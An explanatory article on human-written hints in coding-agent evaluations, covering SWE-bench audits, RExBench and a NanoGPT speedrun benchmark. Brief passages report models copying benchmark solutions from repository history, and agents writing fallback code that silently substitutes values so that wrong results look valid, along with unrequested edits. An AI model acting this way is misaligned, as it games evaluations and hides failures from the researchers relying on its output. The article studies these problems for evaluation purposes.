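# Human-written hints in coding-agent evaluations and the guidance agents need for research tasks

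## What coding agents are given and what counts as a hint

A coding agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Researchers evaluate these agents on tasks whose end result a computer can check, such as repairing a bug, adding a feature or re-running a published experiment with one component changed. To find out how much help an agent would have needed to complete a hard task it failed, some evaluators write hints, add them to the task and count how many more runs succeed.

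The meaning of such a count depends on what the agent had before the hint. Suppose the tests for a bug fix look for an exact error message that appears nowhere in the bug report. Adding the message to the report makes an impossible task possible. Naming the faulty function only makes an already possible task easier, because the agent could have searched the code for it. Both additions are single human-written sentences that will probably raise the success rate, but only the function's name helps with the work itself.

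### How an agent works through a task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model then either produces a final message, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

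To fix a bug, the model typically starts by searching the code for words from the bug report. It opens the matching files, may draft a plan (Codex has a tool for keeping one), edits a file, runs the program, reads the error and edits again, though no rule in the cycle enforces this order.

Because the cycle works by appending text, an expert's sentence naming the right file is added to the prompt just as the output of a search that finds the file would be. But the search takes steps and uses up part of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. So a hint can help even an agent that would have found the fact anyway, by leaving more room for the rest of the task.

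Evaluators call the program around the model the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the scaffold and model together. The scaffold can affect the score greatly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 scores on a single benchmark ranging from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a scaffold named CodeR.

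### Scoring by running the result

Most coding benchmarks judge an agent's code by running it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern. Its tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub, and each one pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. The rest already passed on the old code and are used to detect fixes that break something else. A run succeeds only if every test passes. The developers' own change, called the gold solution, is a working implementation that proves the task is possible.

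This way of scoring is inexpensive and objective, and it ignores how the code looks. However, a correct solution fails if it gives a function a different name from the one the tests import, a limitation that matters a good deal below.

A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators run each task several times. If an agent passes task *i* in *c*ᵢ of *n* runs, its success rate on that task is *c*ᵢ/*n*, and its success rate on the benchmark is the average over the tasks. A few runs are weak evidence, because an agent that solves a task half the time will pass all of three runs or fail all of them in one case out of four (2 × 0.5³). Some evaluators instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all of them do. For independent runs with success rate *p*, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and *p*ᵏ. At *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3 they are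 98% and 42%, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

Hint experiments compare two success rates. The unaided success rate is the share of runs that succeed with no hints, and the assisted success rate is the share that succeed with a stated kind and amount of help. The hint gain is the assisted rate minus the unaided rate on the same tasks. Everything else has to stay fixed, which is hard because other parts of the setup also affect scores. Anthropic found that machine resources alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 percentage points between the most and the least generous setup. A larger difference appears when spending is limited. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports 41.8% for GPT-5 in its main results and 25.9% in runs with a cost limit of $2, on the same public tasks with the same descriptions.

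### The derivability test

One question separates a hint from the rest of what an agent receives: could the agent have derived this information from its inputs and tools? If it could, supplying the information is a hint. If it could not, and success depends on the information, then the information belongs to the task specification, which is what somebody has to tell the agent before the task is fair. Hints come in several forms. A localization hint tells the agent where to edit or where to find a needed fact, while a step-by-step hint breaks a known solution into stages of implementation. (Studies of whether models report their reasoning truthfully also use the word "hint", for a suggested answer planted in a question, and that is a different thing.)

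Whether an agent "could have" found something should be judged by what a competent engineer could find with the same files, the same tools and a similar amount of time. If the standard were the particular agent being tested, anything a weak model failed to find would count as specification, and nobody could ever give a weak model a hint. OpenAI's reviewers used a standard close to this one when they audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* defines an underspecified prompt as one that omits requirements which the hidden tests enforce and which are "not reasonably inferable". The reviewers' software agents had access to the code of each task they investigated, because nearby code and a project's conventions often resolve apparent ambiguities in the description.

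What counts as a hint also depends on what the agent's environment contains. Most projects keep a log of every change to their code, and if the agent's copy includes later entries, it contains the gold solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from this history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, describes changing the benchmark's official environment to prevent this. Deleting a file or switching off web access can therefore turn a fact from a hint into part of the specification, even if the wording of the task stays the same.

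A model may also recall a required detail from its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway, and its written reasoning contained details from Django's release notes. If recalling the parameter counts as deriving it, the specification differs from model to model and changes with each new one. It seems better to ignore recall when deciding whether a detail is derivable, and to treat such cases as contamination, the usual term for benchmark answers that turn up in training data.

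### Hard cases

Naming the file to edit is normally a localization hint, because a text search would have found it. But if the tests expect a new file at a certain path, the agent cannot find that path by searching, so stating it is part of the specification. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, where an agent can fail through no fault of its own if a task asks for a script without specifying a filepath and the tests assume a particular one.

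A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before they train a model, such as the learning rate. Papers often leave some out. If the evaluator checks the agent's numbers against those of the gold solution, and the missing value appears nowhere in the supplied code, providing the value is part of specifying the task. If the value is in a configuration file three folders down, pointing to it is a hint. An agent could derive other values by trying ten and keeping the best, but this takes computing time. Withholding such a value is fair only if the computing budget covers the search and the evaluator wants a good result rather than an identical one. This is a practical problem for benchmarks such as RExBench, which has agents extend the code of published research.

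A unit test, a short program that checks one piece of behaviour, can be either specification or a hint. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that the library ignores an argument called `copy` and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, including the version numbers in which the argument stops working. The developers agreed on that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see, so giving the agent this test would be specification. When an issue already describes the required behaviour in full, the agent could write an equivalent test itself, so a supplied test is a hint. It is a strong hint because the agent can use it to check exactly whether each attempt works. Some experimenters supply tests for this reason, as an oracle signal, meaning correct information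 that they extract from the known solution or its tests.

The test has to be applied separately to each sentence of a rewritten bug report. The software version that crashed, or the content of a screenshot the model never received, is specification. A remark that the crash comes from a missing check in the login code is a hint, even if it appears in the same paragraph and the rewriter only meant to be clear.

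Whether a relevant paper in the agent's folder counts as a hint depends on the task. If the task is to implement the paper's method, the paper is part of the specification. If the task is to make a training script faster, and an expert adds a paper with a useful trick, the paper is a hint. With web search, the agent could have found the paper on its own. Without web search, it would have had to invent the trick, which is far harder, though a strong researcher might manage it. The derivability test treats the paper as a hint in both cases, even though the paper saves the agent much more work in the second, so the test doesn't measure how large a hint is.

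### The human work inside an "unaided" score

An agent's score without hints still depends on how people prepared the task. SWE-bench originally used issues as written, and many turned out to be unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and the most severe verdict counted. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Counting other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark with its best scaffold, and it solved 33.2% of the new set without any extra guidance. Part of the increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI also found that success rose within individual difficulty levels, which is better explained by removing impossible tasks than by removing hard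 ones.

SWE-bench Pro gave agents more detailed task descriptions. Deng and colleagues collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, leaving out trivial edits. People rewrote each issue as a problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests and the gold solution. If the tests relied on particular function or class names, an "interface" section listed them. Engineers also built a working environment for every project so agents could run the code and its tests immediately.

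In runs from 2025, the two models that Deng and colleagues tested succeeded less than half as often when they received only the problem statement, without the added text.

| Model | Statement, requirements and interface | Statement only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 8.4% | 17.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% | 14.5 points |

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false negatives. With less guidance, the agents wrote more varied solutions, and the tests rejected some valid ones. If this is right, the added text only specifies the task. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because a list of requirements also breaks a feature into parts and points to places in the code. To separate these effects, someone would have to check the failed runs by hand and count those that had resolved the issue.

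The paper's example task mixes specification with hints. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book, and asks the agent to add Google Books as a fallback source of book data. One requirement gives the exact web address for staging the data. This is specification, and Deng and colleagues cite it as a detail the agent would not otherwise have. Another requires adding `google_books` to a list named `STAGED_SOURCES` in `openlibrary/core/imports.py`. The agent could find this existing list by searching, so the path is a localization hint in a sentence that otherwise states required behaviour. A further requirement names a script and the function that must replace its old Amazon-only logic, which is close to an implementation step. Deng and colleagues maintain that the requirements never include specific code and do not leak solutions. The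 first claim holds for this example, but the requirements would still save an engineer a fair amount of reading.

The benchmark is still legitimate, since a task without a specification measures guesswork. But "unaided" has no fixed baseline, so a hint gain measured from GPT-5's 25.9% would mean something different from one measured from its 8.4%. An evaluator who reports either gain needs to publish the text that the agent received.

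### What later audits found

Both benchmarks have since proved flawed, in large part because the specifications and tests did not match. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task from the code checker pylint is to show type hints in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. OpenAI also found contamination, since every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold solution or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

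That audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because the auditors examined only tasks with frequent failures. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. It found 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) broken in a review by software agents with a researcher making the final judgement, and 249 (34.1%) in a review where five engineers examined each suspect task. By then, the pass rate of frontier models on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain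 part of this, since they let incomplete fixes through. To pass a task with overly strict tests, a model has to guess correctly, remember the original code or look at the project's history.

### Capability and autonomy

An agent's capability is what it can achieve, and its autonomy is how little human involvement it uses. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability when they design it. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can run alone on a narrow, simple task.

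Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers do not share a definition of "agent". Definitions of autonomy also differ. Lassiter and Bent treat it as a capacity to operate without external guidance, while Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. These definitions can lead to different judgments of an agent that receives hints. If an agent succeeds only after an expert has written it a page of instructions, but then works for six hours without a question, those six hours look highly autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition, whereas the instructions count against its autonomy under Lassiter and Bent's.

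*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) argues that an evaluation should consider both the quality of the result and the amount of human labour behind it. Most of the data-science benchmarks it surveys test either assistants that follow a human's every step or agents that work entirely alone, with little in between. An agent working from an expert's hints falls between the two, even if it gets no further human input after it starts, because the expert has already done part of the work.

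## The hint experiment in RExBench

RExBench is a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can extend published AI research. Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) took the papers and code of 12 studies, most of them on language processing, and devised a new experiment for each. An agent has to change the original code to carry out the new experiment. Edwards and colleagues ran the same agents on the same tasks with no hints, with localization hints, and with both localization and step-by-step hints, so their results show each agent's hint gain at each level of help.

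### Tasks and scoring

One task builds on Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model explores several lines of reasoning before it answers. Another builds on a study of a neural network trained on records of the board game Othello, and a third on COGS, a test of whether models can handle new combinations of familiar words. Members of the RExBench team co-wrote at least four of the 12 original papers, so they knew some of this code firsthand.

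Nobody had implemented the RExBench extensions before, and Edwards and colleagues keep their gold solutions private. To prevent contamination, they also ask users on the dataset page not to publish their agents' outputs. A model may still have been trained on the original papers and code.

When an agent finishes, an evaluation program applies its edits to the original code and runs the result, with a limit of 12 hours. No gold solution needs more than six. Edwards and colleagues then report three measures:

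- File recall is the share of the files changed in the gold solution that the agent also changed.
- Execution success is the share of runs in which the agent's program ran to the end.
- Final success is the share of runs in which the program also produced the right numbers.

When the gold solution gives the same output every time, the agent's numbers are correct if they match it. Many experiments involve random sampling or training, so their numbers vary slightly between runs. For these, Edwards and colleagues ran the gold solution five times and accept any result within two standard deviations.

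Even a perfect agent would probably fail some runs on tasks with this tolerance. If results are normally distributed, about 95% of them fall within two standard deviations of the true mean. But here the mean and standard deviation are estimated from only five runs, so a sixth run of the same program has about an 86% chance of landing within two estimated standard deviations of the estimated mean. The chance is lower if several numbers all have to pass.

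Each agent attempted each of the 12 tasks five times, so a success rate covers 60 runs. A single run accounts for 1.7 percentage points of that rate, and all five runs of a task account for 8.3.

The main experiment covers 12 agents, which pair six language models from late 2024 to August 2025 with each of two scaffolds. In OpenHands, the model works in the cycle described for Codex and can search the code, read files, browse the web and edit over as many as 250 steps. Aider had a much simpler setup, in which the model sees the instructions and a list of the project's files, picks the ones to change, and then writes all its edits at once. Neither scaffold let the model run Python, the language of most of the research code.

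### What the agent knows before any hint

The full instruction for one task shows how much information an "unaided" agent receives. WinoDict, the paper behind this task, tests whether language models can learn a new word from its definition. In the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large," a reader has to understand "large" to know what "it" refers to. WinoDict replaces this key word with an invented one and adds a definition at the end. The extension uses an existing English word instead, so the model being tested has to ignore the word's usual meaning. The hypothesis is that this is harder than learning an invented word, and that the difficulty may depend on how common the borrowed word is.

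The instruction explains all of this and then specifies the experiment. The agent must sample replacement words from three groups: the most frequent words, the least frequent words and all words. The first two groups are the top and bottom 20% of a frequency list for nouns, verbs and adverbs, and the top and bottom 35% for adjectives. Each replacement must match the original word's part of speech and grammatical form, so a past-tense verb must be replaced with another past-tense verb. The instruction gives the names of the four files that contain the frequency lists, the two software libraries for inflection, the location of the language model to test, the number of worked examples per prompt and the prompt template. It also names the three output files and the script that must run everything. The agent must leave the rest of the code unchanged.

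Most of this is specification under the derivability test. An agent could not find the 35% cutoff for adjectives by searching, and according to the instruction, the model's location may not be visible in the project. The inflection libraries are probably specification too, because a different library could produce different word forms and so different results. The folder with the frequency lists is closer to a localization hint, since an agent could have found it by listing the project's files.

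The agent must still work out how the existing code inserts invented words and tracks their grammatical form, write the code for sampling and inflection, and connect the new datasets to the old experiment. But somebody else has already chosen the hypothesis, the comparison, the settings and the tools.

### Localization hints and step-by-step hints

Edwards and colleagues wrote the hints to check that the tasks could be solved and to find out where the difficulty lay if agents did badly without help.

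Some localization hints name the place to edit, as in "You would need to edit test_function() in src/testfile.py". Others point the agent to a file to read, for example by noting that the README file describes the hyperparameters. A few state a fact that is in the agent's files but hard to find, such as "Use ID #1014 for the special token". Stating the fact gives the agent more help than naming a file to read, because the agent no longer has to find the fact or recognize it as relevant.

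Agents that received the step-by-step hints also received the localization hints, so the experiment has no condition with step-by-step hints alone. Edwards and colleagues expected the step-by-step hints to raise success rates substantially.

The experiment showed that ten of the 12 tasks are possible, but no agent solved the other two with any amount of help. Those two have gold solutions, but that doesn't prove that the instructions are sufficient for someone who has never seen the solutions.

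### Results with OpenHands

The table shows final success for the OpenHands agents. It includes Claude 4.5 Opus, which Edwards and colleagues tested after submitting the paper.

| Model | No hints | Localization hints | Localization and step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
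| o4-mini | 8% | 22% | 13% |
| o1 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Localization hints raised the success rate of every model except DeepSeek-R1, by 8 to 20 points. The step-by-step hints did not bring the expected further rise. Compared with localization hints alone, success rates were higher for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, unchanged on average for Claude 4 Sonnet, and lower for the other four models. Several of these differences amount to only a few runs, so the order of the last two columns is uncertain for any single model. Still, if a breakdown of the known solution helped as much as Edwards and colleagues expected, more than two of the seven models should have improved.

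The figures in the Claude 4.5 Opus row may be slightly too high. On the Instruction Tuning task, the detailed results give this agent 60% final success without hints but 0% execution success. Both cannot be right, because a program has to run before it can produce the right numbers. The same conflict appears with localization hints. If the final success figures are the wrong ones, the 42% is 5 points too high and the 62% is about 3 points too high.

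The other measures help show where the difficulty lay. Without hints, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet had a file recall of 76%, so it usually found the main files to edit without being told. Localization hints left its execution success unchanged at 68%, but the share of completed programs that gave the right result rose from about 49% to 63%. For this agent, the hints seem to have corrected details that make a working program compute the wrong thing. Adding step-by-step hints raised execution success to 78%, but final success stayed at 43% because a larger share of the completed programs gave the wrong result.

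Hints can also reduce an agent's work without changing the outcome. Claude 4.5 Opus took an average of 88 turns per task without hints and 69 with both kinds of hints, and Claude 4 Sonnet processed about a quarter less text with both kinds than with none. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet took more turns with both kinds than with none.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a base level of competence to use hints, because hints tended to help less where the unaided success rate was zero. A simple model shows why that could happen. Suppose a run succeeds only if the agent finds the right places and facts, with probability *f*, and then implements the experiment correctly, with probability *m*. The unaided success rate is *fm*. Perfect localization hints raise *f* to 1, so the hint gain is *m*(1 − *f*). If *m* is close to zero, the gain is too, even when *f* is low.

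The evidence for a threshold is mixed. o1 gained 8 points from 0%, nearly as much as Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained 10 points from a far higher start. o4-mini started at 8% and gained 14 points, more than Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5 gained with localization hints.

### Results with aider

With aider, the same hints produced smaller and less regular changes.

| Model | No hints | Localization hints | Localization and step-by-step hints |
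|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 23% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 13% | 20% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 20% | 17% |
| o1 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini improved clearly with localization hints. o4-mini's gain of 17 points is one of the largest in the experiment, although it had succeeded in two of 60 runs without hints. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hints are useless below a fixed level of competence.

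The scaffold probably explains much of the difference. A localization hint is most useful to an agent that can look at the place it names. With aider, the model cannot open another file after it starts writing, so a hint to read the README helps only if the README is among the files the model had already picked. The errors fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs crashed 73 times with aider from trying to open a file that did not exist, compared with 11 times with OpenHands, where the model could list the files and check.

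Claude 4.5 Opus is the strangest case, since its success rate fell from 23% to 13% with localization hints, and its file recall fell from 79% to 56%. Telling a model which files to edit is unlikely to make it edit the wrong ones, and most of the drop in success may instead come from runs that ended with no edits. Across all three conditions, 17 of this agent's 180 runs ended that way. If all 17 were in the condition with localization hints, they would reduce file recall there from 79% to about 57%, almost exactly the observed value, and the success rate from 23% to about 17%. It is unclear why the model would return nothing more often in that condition.

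DeepSeek-R1 with aider is the extreme case of the same problem. It made no edits in 111 of 180 runs, and a description of the solution can't help an agent that makes no edits. Edwards and colleagues attribute close to a third of its failures to overthinking, in which the model generated a very long chain of reasoning and often never got to the code.

### "Below 44%" and 62%

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2026) was published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The published abstract still puts agents' best performance with hints "below 44%", but an appendix reports 62%.

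The difference comes from when the results were produced. The first version of *RExBench* (June 2025) covered nine agents in three scaffolds, and the best result with hints was below 40%. The main experiment in the revised paper covers 12 agents, and the best of these, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet or with GPT-5, reached 43% with hints. Edwards and colleagues later ran Claude 4.5 Opus and added its results to the appendix without changing the abstract. So "below 44%" is correct for the main experiment, but the best result in the paper is 18 points higher.

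Claude 4.5 Opus also changes what the older figures mean. Without hints it reached 42%, about as high as the best earlier agents with hints. The help that an expert had to write for a model of mid-2025 was worth roughly as much, on average, as switching to a newer model. The newer model then gained another 20 points from localization hints, so it had not outgrown them. (The same appendix gives 19% as the unaided rate of aider with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper's own results by task average 13%, so the 19% looks like a mistake, and the improvement with aider was larger than the appendix implies.)

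There seem to be no results on all 12 tasks for any model newer than Claude 4.5 Opus. A mirrored copy of Edwards and colleagues' leaderboard contains 27 entries, three runs for each of the nine agents in the first version of the paper, and no later submissions. The only test of another model covers two tasks, COGS and Othello, which Edwards adapted for Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved Othello in all three runs. It solved COGS in all three runs on Harbor and in two of three in the original setup. But OpenHands with the older Claude 4 Sonnet had already solved both tasks every time without hints, so these results don't show how newer models would do on the ten harder tasks. It is therefore unknown how much models of 2026 would still gain from the hints.

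### The Othello case

On the Othello task, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all five runs without hints and in all five with localization hints. It failed in all five when it also received the more detailed step-by-step hints.

Edwards and colleagues compared the agent's code in these conditions. The step-by-step hints told the agent to use a particular helper function, which it could not use correctly. With less detailed hints, it had written the same logic itself, and that code worked.

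The hint was correct. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task in all five runs with it, and o4-mini's success rate rose from 40% without hints to 100% with it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a task can have several equally good solutions, that models differ in which of these they can implement, and that the step-by-step hints led Claude 3.7 Sonnet away from the one it could implement easily.

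Edwards and colleagues could choose this example from many combinations of agents, tasks and hints, some of which would probably show extreme changes by chance alone. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, though, because the code shows the specific mistake and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same thing in the other scaffold. With aider, it solved the Othello task in three of five runs without hints, three of five with localization hints and none with step-by-step hints.

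The average success rate of OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40% to 35% when it received the step-by-step hints. The Othello task alone accounts for this drop. Each task is worth 8.3 percentage points, so the average would have risen to 43% if the agent had kept solving that task.

All five failed programs ran to the end without an error message. A researcher who gave this agent the detailed hints but had no gold solution for comparison would have received a complete set of results and no sign that anything was wrong.

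### Silent errors and unrequested edits

Edwards and colleagues separate explicit errors, where the program does not run properly, from implicit errors, where it runs but gives the wrong result. Explicit errors are easy to find in the logs. The most common were invalid values, such as a wrong parameter or a prompt in the wrong format, and runs that produced no edits. For implicit errors, experts had to read the agent's changes, and even the people who had written the gold solutions could not always trace the cause.

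Stronger models made more implicit errors. Edwards and colleagues counted 6 for OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because Claude 4 Sonnet's programs crashed less and only a program that finishes can give a wrong answer. A fairer measure is the share of completed programs with plausible but wrong results. Judging by the average rates without hints, that share was about 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 51% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 57% for GPT-5. The newest model, Claude 4.5 Opus, does not continue the trend. Its share was between 40% and 48%, depending on how one resolves the conflict in its results.

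Some implicit errors came from code meant to prevent crashes. In a task that involved rearranging the grammatical structure of sentences, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 both misused a class from a language-processing library, which caused an error. Their code caught the error and used the original paper's sentence structure instead, so the program kept running with no sign of a problem. In another case, GPT-5 failed to extract a value from a library's output, and its code substituted zero, so the new experiment reproduced the original paper's numbers exactly.

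Other errors came from over-editing, where the agent changes things it was not asked to change. In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet modified a field in a settings file that fed into one of the experimental conditions. In another, GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, so the evaluation could not find the results. The WinoDict instruction explicitly tells agents to keep everything else unchanged, but Edwards and colleagues found that such an instruction was not enough to prevent over-editing.

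About two in three implicit errors were mistakes of logic, and the rest were wrong values, such as an incorrect hyperparameter. Edwards and colleagues judged how hard 24 of these errors would be to repair. Sixteen needed only a small local fix, four needed a local change of logic, and four needed a revision of the whole approach. An expert who knew where to look could have fixed many of these runs quickly, but mistakes are hard to find when the program appears to work.

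### The number of lines to change

Edwards and colleagues also tested what makes an extension difficult, using a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to success. The four factors were the number of lines changed in the gold solution, the number of files in the original project, the project's popularity on GitHub and the paper's citation count. Success was lower on tasks whose gold solutions changed more lines (coefficient −0.038, *p* < 0.01). Popularity was statistically significant but had a negligible effect, and the other two factors were not significant.

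A link between length and difficulty is plausible, since every additional line is another chance to make a mistake. But the significance level overstates the evidence. All four factors are properties of the task, and there are only 12 tasks. The regression adjusts only for differences between models, so it treats repeated attempts at the same task as separate evidence about length. A few long tasks that are hard for some other reason could produce the same result.

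### Limits of the experiment

The largest restriction is that the agents could not run Python, which Edwards and colleagues disabled to limit running times. Agents normally run code as they work, and doing so would often reveal a wrong path or an invalid parameter within seconds. For this reason, they recommend giving future agents a place to run short pieces of code.

The restriction lowers the unaided success rate and makes the gain from hints harder to interpret. If an agent could have found the correct token ID by running the code and inspecting the output, part of the hint's value comes from replacing a tool that the experimenters took away. An agent with Python might gain less from the same hints, or it might gain more because it could test the suggested steps as it followed them. RExBench contains no comparison that would show which.

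The benchmark is also small. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reliably separate models of similar ability and say it would benefit from more tasks. Running each task five times reduces the noise between attempts, but the results still depend on which tasks were chosen. If one more task had resembled Othello, the average effect of step-by-step hints on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have looked much worse.

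Finally, the instructions are far clearer than those a researcher usually gets. Edwards and colleagues made them as self-contained and unambiguous as they could, since otherwise two correct implementations might give different numbers. They contrast this with an adviser who asks a PhD student, "How about we try X this time?" The student then has to decide what X means, usually by trying several versions that fail. In RExBench, an expert makes these decisions before the agent starts, and the task instructions include them even in the runs without hints.

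## Pseudocode, prose and mini-papers as hints in the NanoGPT speedrun

While RExBench varied how much of a solution the agent received, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark mainly varies the form of the hint. It presents the same program change as pseudocode (an outline in code-like notation), as prose or as a short imitation of a research paper, and measures how much of the change's benefit an agent can reproduce from each. Its agents also had an advantage over those in RExBench because the scaffold ran their code after every attempt.

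### The speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trains on web text using eight Nvidia H100 processors. Contestants can change almost anything else in the training script, and they publish the code of every record.

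The first script took 45 minutes to train the model in mid-2024, and by May 2025 the record was under three minutes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when training took 1.43 minutes.

Some records made much deeper changes than others. Record 3 introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training). Developers later used Muon for much larger models such as Kimi K2. Record 18 only lowered one constant from 30 to 15.

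### Nineteen tasks and three hint formats

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the first 21 records into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent starts with the training script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The 21 records give 20 such steps, but the benchmark leaves out one that only upgraded PyTorch, the library the script uses.

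Without hints, the agent knows the target and the rules and can try any improvement it likes, as the human contestants could. With hints, it also receives a description of what the next record changed. DeepSeek-R1 drafted all the hints, and people then checked them and edited them where necessary, so they are human-verified rather than human-written. They come in three formats:

- The pseudocode outlines the main changes to the algorithm and leaves out implementation details.
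- The text description explains in prose what changed, why it helped and which technical difficulties it involved.
- The mini-paper covers the same material under headings such as "Abstract" and "Methodology". The instructions for drafting it asked R1 to include the pseudocode.

The hints are detailed. In the first task, which cuts the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, one change is a new way of encoding each word's position in the text. The pseudocode shows how to calculate this by splitting two sets of vectors into halves, then combining the halves using stored sines and cosines. It also gives the new batch size. The text description lists the same changes, with a claimed benefit for most of them.

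The human check did not catch every mistake. The text description for this task calls a learning rate increase from 0.0015 to 0.0018 threefold, but it is 20%. The mini-paper reports results for a 355-million-parameter model, which is never trained in this task.

All three formats are hints under the derivability test, since human contestants found all of these changes from the same starting scripts. They reveal much more than a localization hint because they contain both the idea and a plan for implementing it. The step-by-step hints in RExBench are the closest equivalent, but there the task instructions already included the idea.

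### The fraction of speedup recovered

Zhao and colleagues score each run by the fraction of speedup recovered, or FSR:

FSR = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

Suppose the old record takes 10 minutes, the new record takes 8, and the agent's script takes 9.2. The agent saved 0.8 of a possible 2 minutes, so its FSR is 0.4, or 40%. A script that only matches the old record scores 0, one that matches the new record scores 1, and one slower than the old record scores below 0. The benchmark score is the average over the 19 tasks.

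An agent could reach an FSR of 40% by fully reproducing 40% of the records and failing on the rest, or by recovering 40% of the speedup on every record, so an FSR of 40% is different from a success rate of 40%. The gain from a hint on this benchmark is likewise a difference in recovered speedup, so it isn't comparable with the percentage-point gains in RExBench.

The average also gives every task the same weight, although the first record in the series saved 13.6 minutes and the last about 3.5 seconds. On the last task, a one-second timing error changes the score by 28 points. Zhao and colleagues re-ran the human scripts three times on their own machines to make the times comparable, and their results closely track the published records. But an agent that keeps the fastest of many noisy runs will look slightly better than it is.

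### Models and search methods

The experiment used four models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model worked inside a search program with a budget of 20 steps. At every step, the model edited the script through aider, one of the two scaffolds in RExBench. The script then ran for at most an hour, and a model summarised the output.

Zhao and colleagues compared five search methods. Flat search starts every attempt from the original script and keeps the fastest result. The other four, tree, forest, AIDE and multi-AIDE, build on earlier attempts. Tree and forest always continue from the best script so far, while AIDE and multi-AIDE spend about half their steps trying to repair scripts that crashed.

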